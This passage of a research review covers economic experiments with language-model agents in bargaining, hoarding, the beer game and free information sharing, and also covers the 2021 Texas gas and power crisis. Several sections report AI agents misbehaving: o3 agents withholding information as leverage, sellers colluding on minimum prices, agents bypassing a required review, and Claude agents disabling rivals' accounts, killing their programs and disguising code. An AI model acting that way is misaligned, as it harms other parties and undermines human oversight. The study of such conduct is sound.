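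Delay causes the largest loss in the table, but its importance depends on the setting. The experimenters told the agents that profits shrank with each round, by 10% for a patient agent and by as much as 60% for an impatient one. Liang and Xu describe this as a stress test. Messages between programs take seconds, so three rounds instead of one would cost a real firm very little. When agents hold food, water and power, delay does more harm if a settlement goes without water while they negotiate.

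The loss-making contracts are a more serious problem. Although the agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money, the baseline models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, still reached agreements that lost one side money in almost a fifth of cases. A resource holder whose agent accepts such contracts may do better by not supplying at all. The problem was almost absent in the mid-tier and flagship models, which were themselves older than the newest models of late 2026.

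The agents' division of the gains depended on which company made the model. When copies of one model bargained with each other, the buyer received about 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. More capable models achieved larger total gains but didn't reliably win a larger share when bargaining with other companies' models. Qwen's flagship model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to models from the other companies. The patience stated in the prompt had an even larger effect on the division, and a firm can set that figure however it likes, regardless of how much it would actually lose from delay.

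These negotiations provide little evidence about what happens when neither side knows whether a deal is possible. Bergemann and colleagues studied that case by having five leading models play both buyer and seller in 15,000 negotiations. The best model opened far from its own limit and conceded gradually. It had both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement, although a tough bargainer might be expected to close fewer deals. The most accommodating model had the smallest share and the fewest agreements when it played the buyer.

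Bergemann and colleagues say gradual concessions succeed because they sort trading partners. A seller that starts with a high price and lowers it sells early to buyers who value the good highly, and later to those who value it less. This works only if there is time for many offers, which may be why exact information did so much damage in the auction with a single offer.

Training could improve either the terms agents negotiated or how often they reached a deal, but had trouble improving both. When Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of negotiation, the models' share of the gains roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error brought the number of deals back up but reduced the models' share. The reward was the same for sensibly walking away as for accepting a bad deal, so the models learned to agree.

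### Several traders and complementary inputs

Negotiations between two agents leave out a third agent whose resource can make the other two resources worthless. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) includes more traders by adapting the board game *Sidereal Confluence*. Each player owns converters that turn particular combinations of resources into more valuable ones, but starts every turn without enough of the right inputs. The players negotiate binding trades in ordinary language, run their converters, and then bid in sealed auctions for colonies and technologies that increase later production.

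The models nearly always took valid actions, and stronger ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash generally finished with more than GPT-4o-mini. But they often misvalued resources, even when given a list of values. Ships, which serve as money in the auctions, had a listed value of 1. One agent gave three units of industry, worth 3, for one ship and rated it a very good deal. Another asked for goods worth 5.5 in return for a ship, right after the prompt had stated the ship's value. Feng and colleagues suspect that the models associate ships with scarcity and importance instead of using the listed value.

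Feng and colleagues also found the agents too passive. In one game, an agent held a scarce token that several others wanted. It accepted the first reasonable offer without making a counteroffer or asking whether anyone would offer more. They count this as a failure because the agent could have earned more. For the group, though, this is a much smaller problem than a holder demanding too much. Accepting a low offer moves gains from one agent to another, and the token still goes to someone who can use it. The group loses only if another buyer would have made better use of it.

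Poor planning did more harm to production. Agents saved resources and balanced their stocks from turn to turn, but failed to buy productive assets early enough to benefit from them. Each decision looked sensible by itself, but the agents still ended up with too little to convert into points.

Feng and colleagues measure success by final holdings and by rankings from a 20-game tournament. They don't report how often the agents reached agreement or what share of the possible gains they realised, so readers can't tell from the scores whether a poor result came from missed trades or bad investments. Each resource also has a listed value, so a player who is short of one can still trade or keep the others. Lacking one resource therefore does less harm than it would to a player who needed all three.

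## How hoarding spreads a shortage from one resource to the others

In the games so far, a bad round did no lasting damage, because every holder could supply 10 units again in the next one. But if each holder needs the other resources to produce its own, a shortage in one round lowers output in the next. For example, a farm needs water and power, a pumping station needs power and food for its crew, and a power station needs cooling water and food for its crew.

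If a pump breaks and the water holder delivers less than usual, the farm and the power station produce less in the next round. The water holder then receives less food and power, so it can't return to normal even if it has repaired the pump. All three now expect more shortages, and each can prepare by *hoarding*, which means keeping back more stock than it currently needs. But whatever one holder keeps back doesn't reach the others, so output falls further and everyone has more reason to hoard. A holder that receives a small delivery may not know whether its supplier produced little or stored the rest, but either explanation is a reason to expect further shortages.

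Fear can start this process even if nothing has broken. Suppose each of the three holders starts at 100% of its normal output and keeps back 20% of what it produces each round. A holder's output in the next round equals the scarcest input it receives, with every resource measured as a percentage of its normal level.

| Round | Each holder produces | Keeps back | Passes on | Has in store afterwards |
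|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 | 64 | 13 | 51 | 49 |
| 4 | 51 | 10 | 41 | 59 |
| 5 | 41 | 8 | 33 | 67 |
| 6 | 33 | 7 | 26 | 74 |

After five rounds of modest caution, output is down by two thirds. The missing goods still exist, because what each holder passes on and what it has in store always add up to 100. If all three emptied their stores in round 6, each would pass on 100 and production would be back to normal in round 7. But if the food holder did this alone, the water holder would receive plenty of food and only 26 units of power, so it would still produce only 26. The holders face the same strategic uncertainty as a group stuck at zero supply, and each of them now also has a store to lose. (The example assumes that stored goods keep indefinitely.)

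One hoarder is enough to reduce the output of all three resources. If only the water holder keeps back a fifth, food and power output fall to 80 in round 2. The water holder then receives 80 of each, so water output also falls to 80 in round 3. Output keeps falling by a fifth every two rounds, half as fast as when everyone hoards. If two of the three hoard, output falls as fast as if all of them did.

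### When a reserve protects the group

The example is harsh because the holders have no slack, so any unit they store is a unit that production needed. Suppose instead that one unit of each input makes g units of output, up to a capacity of 100, and that every holder keeps back a share h. As long as output is below capacity, each round multiplies it by

g · (1 − h)

Output shrinks if g multiplied by the share the holders release is less than 1, and recovers if it is more than 1. With g = 1.25, the holders can keep back a fifth forever without shrinking output. If they keep back 30%, the product is 0.875 and output falls by an eighth each round.

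At full output with g = 1.25, a holder needs to receive only 80 units of each input to produce 100, so the other 20 can be stored without reducing anyone's output. If a drought halves the water supply for one round, a water holder with 30 units in store can release them, deliver 80 instead of 50, and keep everyone at full output. If the water holder has no store, food and power fall to 62.5 in the next round. If the holders then pass on everything they make, output rises to 78, 98 and then 100 over the following three rounds. If they keep storing a fifth, which was harmless before the drought, output stays at 62.5.

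A reserve therefore helps if the holders fill it while they have a surplus and release it during the shortage. It also has to last until the shortage ends. The 30 units cover one round of drought, so a three-round drought would take 90. A smaller reserve only postpones the shortage, although the delay is useful if it gives someone time to mend the pump.

Frightened holders tend to do the opposite and fill their stores during the shortage. Suppose each one keeps back the same percentage as its last deliveries fell short of normal. If a storm cuts every delivery to 85, each holder can still produce 100, keeps back 15% and passes on 85, and the situation gets no worse. If the storm cuts deliveries to 75, this happens:

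| Round | Each holder receives | Produces | Keeps back | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 94 | 25% | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 88 | 30% | 62 |
| 3 | 62 | 77 | 38% | 48 |
| 4 | 48 | 60 | 52% | 28 |
| 5 | 28 | 36 | 72% | 10 |

The decline is slow at first and then accelerates, because agents keep back a larger share as output falls. The tipping point is at 80, the smallest delivery that supports full production. Two storms of nearly the same strength can therefore have very different outcomes, and the worse one is hard to recognize from output in the first round or two.

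This example assumes a rule for how holders behave. Agents may also respond to scarcity by trading more. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) counted 29 trades at a medium level of scarcity and between 8 and 16 at lower and higher levels. These counts come mostly from one run per setting with one older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A full water tank protects the settlement against a broken pump, but it doesn't replace the food that the pump crew needs. A holder that worries about its suppliers is therefore better off stockpiling their resources than its own, which it does by ordering more than it uses.

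### Gas and electricity in Texas, February 2021

In Texas, natural gas and electricity depend on each other in this way and have separate operators. Many of the state's power stations burn gas, and gas wells and processing plants run on electricity. In February 2021, during a long spell of extreme cold, both failed together. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died.

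The main account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. It covers Texas and neighbouring parts of the south central United States from 8 to 20 February. There were 4,124 instances of generating units breaking down, running at reduced output or failing to start, across 1,045 units. For two days, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lacked an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of its record winter demand.

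Gas shortages reached the power stations first. Wells froze, and icy roads kept crews from reaching them. At the lowest point, gas production in Texas was 70% below its January average. Power stations had to compete with household heating for the remaining gas, and many had bought gas or pipeline space on terms that didn't guarantee delivery. Only 29% of the gas-fired units that failed for lack of fuel had firm contracts for both gas and pipeline space.

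Then the power shortage reached the gas industry. Early on 15 February, so many generators had failed that ERCOT was minutes away from losing another 17,000 megawatts and possibly the whole grid. It ordered controlled blackouts, which peaked at 20,000 megawatts and lasted nearly three days. Local utilities exempted customers they had listed as critical, such as hospitals, but most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed were not on those lists. Some blackouts therefore cut power to the wells and processing plants that supplied the power stations. ERCOT had not foreseen this, because it decides how much demand to disconnect and leaves the utilities to carry it out.

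Freezing equipment did more damage than this loop, as the causes of the two shortages show.

| What failed | Share due to cold and freezing | Share due to trouble with the other resource |
|---|---|---|
| Generating units (by number of failures) | 44.2% | 27.3% (gas supply) |
| Gas production (by volume lost) | 58% | 21.5% to 23.5% (loss of power) |

FERC and NERC report both figures in the last cell for the whole event. Another 21% of generator failures were mechanical or electrical, and these also became more common as temperatures fell.

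Multiplying the two shares in the right-hand column suggests that about 6% of generator failures trace back to gas facilities that had lost power, if generator failures were proportional to the loss of gas. The estimate is crude because one share counts failures and the other measures gas. It also includes gas facilities that lost power because the weather brought down a line, which FERC and NERC could not separate from those that lost it in a controlled blackout.

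The timing also indicates that the blackouts did not start the gas shortage, though they probably made it worse. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% had already failed by 14 February, before any controlled blackout. Lack of power accounted for 18.1% of lost gas production on the gas industry's day that began that morning, which included only the first hours of the blackouts. Three days later, it accounted for 21.6% of a larger loss.

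The shortage spread to a third resource, water, when power cuts and burst pipes lowered water pressure. Officials told more than 14 million people in cities including Austin, Houston and San Antonio to boil their water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to its water pumping stations.

The shortage in Texas could spread without hoarding, since most of the missing gas and power was never produced. Texas is therefore good evidence for the physical part of the loop, in which a shortage of one resource lowers the output of another, but weak evidence for the part in which fear of a shortage leads to hoarding. Some gas producers came closest to hoarding when they shut down working wells to protect them from freezing, giving up supply during the shortage to save equipment for later. FERC and NERC count these shutdowns together with losses caused by the weather, so how much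 supply they removed is unknown.

Reserves delayed the effect of falling gas production on power stations, because pipeline companies had packed extra gas into their lines and drew on storage. A holder that cuts deliveries only while it is short passes on a shortage without adding to it. The Southwest Power Pool, a neighbouring grid, did this on 15 February. When it lost part of its own imports, it cut its exports to Texas from 815 megawatts to about 560 and disconnected 610 megawatts of its own demand. It restored the exports within about two hours, once it had enough power again.

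### Over-ordering in the beer game

The behavioural half of the loop is easier to see in the beer game, which the engineer Jay Forrester devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Deliveries take about two weeks. Players pay for beer they keep in stock and for orders they can't fill. Their shared goal is to minimise the chain's total cost, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

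In the standard version of the beer game, customers buy 4 cases a week for the first few weeks and 8 a week from then on. This one increase causes large swings in orders further up the supply chain. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1989) used the game to study how people manage stock when their decisions take effect late, and found that players paid too little attention to beer they had already ordered but not received. When a wholesaler runs short, it orders more, sees no improvement the following week because nothing has arrived yet, and orders more again. The distributor mistakes these orders for real demand. When all the beer finally arrives, everyone has far too much and stops ordering. In a later essay, *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper*, Sterman puts the average cost at about ten times the lowest possible.

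Some people hoard even when they have no reason to. Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, examined a version of the beer game in which customer demand never changed, and every player knew this and knew that the others knew it. Prices were fixed, the factory had no capacity limit, and each supplier had only one customer, so nobody could lose beer to a rival. Even so, 22% of the players at some point ordered more than 25 times what customers were buying.

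The process began when some players mistakenly ordered slightly more than they needed, which emptied a supplier's stock. The supplier's customers then received less than they had asked for, so they tried to build a larger safety stock and placed *phantom orders*, asking for more than they needed in the hope of getting enough. Both responses made the supplier look less reliable and its customers less predictable, so each side had more reason to protect itself.

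Sterman and Dogan accept that phantom orders can be rational when customers compete for limited supplies, and the food, water and power holders compete in this way. Suppose the food holder normally sends 10 units each to the water and power holders but has only 18, which it divides in proportion to their orders. If both order 10, each gets 9. If the water holder orders 20 instead, it gets 12 and the power holder gets 6.

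The water holder gains in that round, making 10 units of water instead of 9, but the output of the power holder, which it depends on, falls to 6. In the next round it has plenty of food but only 6 units of power, so it makes 6 units of water, when an honest order would have let it make 9. Holders of complementary resources supply each other, so a holder that takes supplies from a rival customer also takes them from one of its own suppliers. Phantom orders therefore benefit it for a shorter time than hoarding toilet paper benefits a shopper, who doesn't depend on the next shopper's work. A holder that looks only one round ahead would still place phantom orders.

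In the beer game, a single good passes along a chain. The factory needs nothing from its customers, so it can always brew more however much they over-order, and the shortage ends in a glut. If each player needed the others' output to produce its own, over-ordering could lower production as well as misdirect it, and the late deliveries that end the shortage in the game might never arrive. The game is therefore strong evidence that people over-order when deliveries are delayed, but it doesn't measure how far production would fall among resource holders that depend on one another.

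### Language models in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play all four roles and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Older models such as GPT-4o mini had costs roughly twice those of the student teams. With no special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77% lower.

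The averages hide large differences between runs. Each model played the same 25-week game 30 times, with the same customer demand and instructions.

| Agents in all four roles | Average total cost | Cost of the worst run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 |

Long and colleagues call the pattern in these differences *agent bullwhip*, after the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow from one stage of a supply chain to the next. The retailer's orders varied little between runs, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences also grew from week to week, because an unusual order early in the game left an agent with too much or too little stock, which affected its later orders. This happened even when customers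 bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents' own decisions caused the instability.

Asking the model for the same decision 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't make the runs more alike. The majority vote didn't correct the model's errors because most of the answers shared them. The model overreacted to unfilled orders and overlooked beer that was already on its way, much as Sterman's players did.

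The bullwhip effect can occur even when all the players have the same reasoning ability. Each of Long and colleagues' chains used one model in all four roles, and orders still became unstable. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), which also simulates the game with language-model agents, attributes the effect to friction between players who reason at different depths, some reacting only to their own numbers and others thinking about the whole chain. Mixed groups may well have this friction.

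Limiting what agents could order helped more than the vote did. In one experiment, each Qwen-3 4B agent could spend no more than twice total customer demand over the game. Average cost fell by 22%, and the cost of the worst run fell by 45%. In an earlier comparison in the same paper, a budget reduced this model's costs by only 3%, so the saving probably depends on how tight the limit is. Budgets cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. A spending limit stops phantom orders without requiring the agents to trust one another, but if it is too tight, it also prevents an agent from ordering more when its needs have really risen.

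Giving the agents more information did not always help. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week lowered costs for all the models, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand had varied helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current figure alone. Information about stocks and beer in transit, which usually helps people, helped the agents little and often made the swings larger. An agent that publishes the size of its reserve therefore can't assume that the figure will reassure other agents.

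Training gave the largest improvement (last row of the table), but only when the four roles trained together. In joint training, one model learned from the experience of all four roles and then played each one separately, seeing only that role's information. When the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each had a separate model that learned only from that role's costs, the agents did worse than untrained Qwen-3 4B.

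Long and colleagues tried several ways of scoring decisions in the joint version. The one that worked best, which they used for their main results, judged each decision by the later costs of the agent that made it. An agent's own costs were therefore a good enough guide when all four roles contributed to one model, which differs slightly from their conclusion that agents need to learn from the costs of the whole system. The separate models lacked that shared experience, and each had to learn while three partners were changing their behaviour too. Agents holding food, water and power for different owners would be in the same position as the separate models, unless the owners agreed to train them together.

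## Language-model agents that withhold when sharing is free

Most of the agents described so far had a reason to withhold. Supplying others would have left them worse off, or they wanted a better price, or they feared a shortage. Yadav and colleagues removed these motives to see whether language-model agents would then share. Of the experiments with language models, theirs is the closest to the food, water and power game, because each agent starts as the only holder of things the others need.

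### An office with free sharing

Ten agents work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and only one agent holds each piece at the start. Every agent always has two tasks. Each task requires four pieces, picked at random from the 100, and earns $10,000 when an agent that has all four submits it. The agent then gets a new task. An agent that starts with ten pieces has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of already holding the four it needs for a task, so agents can complete almost no tasks without sharing.

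A public directory shows who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can send as many messages and pieces as it likes, at no cost, and it keeps a copy of whatever it sends. It can also send a false value, which halves what the recipient's task earns but doesn't affect the sender. An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits itself, so answering a request doesn't change its own revenue. However, the experimenters told every agent to maximise the whole company's revenue and to cooperate with the others. An agent that follows this instruction should answer every request truthfully.

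The group does best when each agent asks for every missing piece, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it is complete. Pieces that an agent requests in one round arrive in time for its turn in the next, so a task takes two rounds. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in the whole game. Simple programs that followed this plan averaged 204, because sharing spreads the pieces and a few tasks then need no requests. Yadav and colleagues call this result perfect play and measure the models against it.

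The four pieces of a task are perfect complements, so one agent's refusal to share can greatly reduce the group's total. Suppose nine agents follow the plan and the tenth sends nothing. About 35% of the other agents' tasks need at least one of its ten pieces and can't be finished. If agents can't discard tasks, each impossible task fills one of an agent's two slots for the rest of the game. On average, the nine would finish between three and four tasks each instead of 20. The group's total would fall from 200 to about 53, including 20 finished by the agent that shared nothing.

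Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 and ran each one five times, with the same model playing all ten agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.9% of perfect play. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50.4%, while the company's more capable o3 reached only 16.9%. The ranking stayed broadly the same in games of 10 or 30 rounds. With 20 agents instead of ten, six of the eight models fell further short of perfect play.

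Across the eight models, the correlation between general ability, as rated on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and performance in this game was only 0.16. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation. But with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results establish the more limited claim that a stronger model can do much worse than a weaker one.

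### Unwilling or unable

Agents could score low because they refused to share or because they organised their work badly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software asked the listed holders for every missing piece, and the agents only had to answer requests and submit finished tasks. In the other, software truthfully answered every request, and the agents had to request pieces and submit finished tasks. The table gives the results as a share of perfect play.

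| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

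When software granted every request, the o3 agents reached 94.9%, so they knew what to ask for and when to submit. When software made the requests instead, they reached only 15.2%, because they withheld resources even though the holders had been asked for everything anyone needed. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared more readily but had trouble asking for what they needed. They reached 86.4% when software made the requests, but only 25.6% when they had to ask for themselves, even with every request granted.

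The test is harder to interpret for some other models. o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did much worse with requests automated than with nothing automated, although the software had only taken over one of their jobs. For o3-mini, the share of requests answered fell from 94.6% to 76.5%, and the share of finishable tasks that the agents submitted fell from 95.4% to 60.7%. An agent that has all four pieces and doesn't submit the task isn't withholding anything. Perhaps the automatic requests, repeated every round, distracted the agents from the rest of their work. Yadav and colleagues class o3-mini among the models that fail to cooperate, but it's hard to call agents unwilling when they answer 95% of requests with nothing automated.

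The evidence that o3 withholds is more consistent. Its agents answered about 60% of requests whether software or other agents made them. But withholding doesn't explain all of o3's shortfall either. GPT-5-mini answered only 45% of requests and still finished more than twice as many tasks, partly because it submitted 95% of the tasks it could finish, compared with 45% for o3. The o3 agents submitted everything once software answered the requests, so their withholding and their failure to submit may be connected, but the experiment doesn't show how.

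### What the agents wrote

Each agent had to write a note of its "private thoughts" every round, along with its actions. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for wording that suggests deliberate withholding, such as talk of leverage or of putting one's own tasks first. They left out phrases about waiting for replies, which can be innocent. They found such wording in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's, and at most 0.3% of the notes from each of the other five models.

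The o3 agents wrote as if they were in a market. One described a piece with a value of 100 as "a great bargaining chip", although that value has no effect on what a task earns. Trade-related words appeared 27 times per thousand words in o3's notes and about once per thousand in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Bargaining can stop the work even when both agents are willing to swap, because neither gets anything if each waits for the other to send first.

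Yadav and colleagues conclude that the failures were often deliberate, but accept that a model's written reasons may justify its choices without having caused them. The experiment's design gives more reasons for caution. Agents had to include notes in every reply, and the examples they were given put the notes after the actions. Agents also saw their own earlier notes in every round, so one early mention of leverage could lead to many more. The o3-mini runs in this analysis averaged 27 tasks, compared with 103 in the main results, so the notes can't all come from the same runs as the scores.

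Another quoted note suggests that an o3 agent may have misunderstood the rules. It planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Senders keep a copy of every piece they send, but the printed instructions refer to transferring information and don't explicitly say this. An agent could have noticed it from its own list after sending something. If some o3 agents still believed they would lose what they sent, then as far as they knew, sharing wasn't free, and they were protecting their stock much as a worried food holder would.

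### Instructions, a bonus and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the game. In the first, they told agents to request everything they needed, send what others asked for and submit tasks immediately. In the second, they paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each truthful piece of information. In the third, they hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes. The table shows the average number of tasks finished, out of the 204 in perfect play.

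| Model | No change | Explicit instructions | Bonus for sharing | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

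The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which supports the view that its agents had been withholding because sending brought them nothing. But they still finished only about half of what was possible, even though every piece they sent now earned them money. The bonuses can also be large relative to the value of a task, adding up to $4,000 on a $10,000 task if all four pieces come from other agents.

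Yadav and colleagues summarise the pattern by saying that instructions help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack willingness. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this well. They class it as unwilling, but its output doubled with instructions and rose less with the bonus. The instructions covered asking, sending and submitting, so the improvement could have come from any of the three. The agents may have accepted the general goal of maximising revenue without working out that it meant answering every request.

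Hiding information from the agents gave mixed results that are hard to explain. Yadav and colleagues suspected that the revenue board made agents compete, and several models improved without it. But the same change also removed the agents' earlier notes and gave them less to read, and removing the notes could have broken a habit of bargaining. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, though its runs varied enough that the drop could be due to chance. GPT-4.1-mini doubled its output but still finished only an eighth of the possible tasks.

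### From information to food and water

Information should be easier to share than food, because an agent that sends a sales figure still has it, while one that gives away a loaf has one loaf fewer. Copying also weakens each holder's control, since after one transfer two agents can supply the figure, whereas a food holder stays the only source of food however much it delivers. Agents that withhold information they could share without losing it might therefore withhold even more when sharing leaves them with less.

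Other work suggests that language models do behave differently when helping requires a larger sacrifice or when resources are scarce. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether models would comfort a struggling agent or give something up to help it. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of cases and other models in 27% to 32%, and Claude helped more when it had to give up less. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), trading agents that were low on stock had 58% higher odds of sending a message that the study's main judge model classed as misaligned. With other models as judges, the increase was smaller and could have been chance. The agents may also have been checking facts less carefully when short of stock, rather than trying to mislead anyone.

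Another difference, which works in the opposite direction, is that a food holder benefits from every bundle, while a sender in the office game gets nothing from other agents' tasks. If supplying were free, even a purely selfish holder would supply fully, but a selfish sender has no reason to prefer sending to withholding. Self-interest may partly explain why small models often chose near-full effort in the weakest-link game, where their own earnings depended on it. The office game is therefore better evidence of how agents behave when they have no stake in the outcome than of how holders would behave when they need the bundle themselves.

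All ten agents in a run used the same model, so each agent sent its requests to partners who shared its own habits in answering them. The result with automated answers suggests that a single o3 agent among generous partners would probably do very well, while its partners waited for its pieces. Mixed groups in the threshold game of Huynh and colleagues behaved somewhat like this. Alongside five copies of Grok 4.20, which gave generously, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, about half of its fair share. The group could still reach its target in that game, but generous partners can't replace a piece of information that only one agent holds.

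Groups of agents running the same model can also fail because all their members make the same mistake at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples from experiments with Claude agents. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate, they wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Copies of one model can also agree easily. In a pricing game with a private channel, competing sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

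### Results with newer models

A literature search found no independent replication of the office game and no results for it with 2026 models. The closest newer studies use tasks in which agents hold different facts but work towards a single answer.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave each of two agents half the information needed to solve a problem that one agent could usually solve alone. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and compared each pair with a single copy of the same model that had all the information. The weakest models lost roughly half their success when working in pairs, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. Agents made up facts, failed to ask their partner for missing ones, didn't combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. A prompt that addressed these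 four errors recovered a substantial part of the loss.

This looks like the opposite of what Yadav and colleagues found about capability because the two studies measure different things. In Sun and colleagues' tasks, partners had to produce one answer together, so an agent that held back a fact would spoil its own result. The office agents had separate tasks and earnings, and a board showed who was ahead. More capable models may be better at working together on one problem without being more willing to help with someone else's.

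Anthropic found a much more abrupt improvement in a test of group decisions. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and each agent also knew something the others didn't. Groups using Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using its other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The scores don't separate groups in which an agent never mentioned its fact from groups that heard the fact and ignored it, so they don't measure withholding on its own.

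Training may help with part of the problem. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), agents shared more of their private information after training, and shared it earlier. But in a separate count of failures across three benchmarks, the rate of information withholding was nearly the same in the two conditions (18.5% and 18.7%). *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents with separate tasks and no shared reward often did favours for one another, even when this meant bypassing a required review.

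### Agents that obstruct one another

In an Anthropic experiment on overlapping responsibilities, between 10 and 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often changed the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned the work. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had far fewer clashes, mostly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Giving the agents fixed roles or putting one of them in charge made little difference.

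Keeping to their own files works for agents in a large software project because, unlike the agents that hold food, water and power, they can make themselves less dependent on each other.

A second experiment gave the agents conflicting goals. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Over four hours, the agents found their work undone and soon assumed someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

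Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some an agent had first taken control by force and then given it back. Anthropic concludes that more capable agents aren't necessarily better at coordinating, since they can also use force sooner. It tested only its own models, and each group consisted of copies of one model.

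The three agents could not all succeed, because the program could end up in only one language. Holders of food, water and power can all have what they want, so they have less reason to fight, but they could make the same mistake about each other's motives. If a food holder mistakes a broken pump for a refusal and cuts off food in return, the pump crew goes hungry and the repair takes longer. In Anthropic's experiment, agents called truces when they realised that the others were following conflicting instructions. They then left written messages explaining the problem, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

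## What experiments with one shared pool do and do not show

The agents that fought over a programming language were competing for one shared object. Most experiments on resource dilemmas among AI agents also have several agents draw on a common pool, with no agent the only source of anything. These experiments help explain how language models handle scarcity over time, but some of their lessons may be wrong for agents that hold separate resources.

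### GovSim

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, up to everything in the lake, and all five fish at the same time. The simulation then shows everyone what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and fishing ends. A run lasts at most 12 months.

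Because the fish double, the agents can catch half the stock each month without shrinking it. When the lake is full, that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Catching slightly more than this does little harm at first but a great deal later.

| Each agent's monthly catch | Fish at the start of months 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | The lake lasts |
| 11 | 100, 90, 70, 30 | Empty in month 4 |
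| 12 | 100, 80, 40, 0 | Empty in month 3 |
| 20 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | Empty in month 1 |

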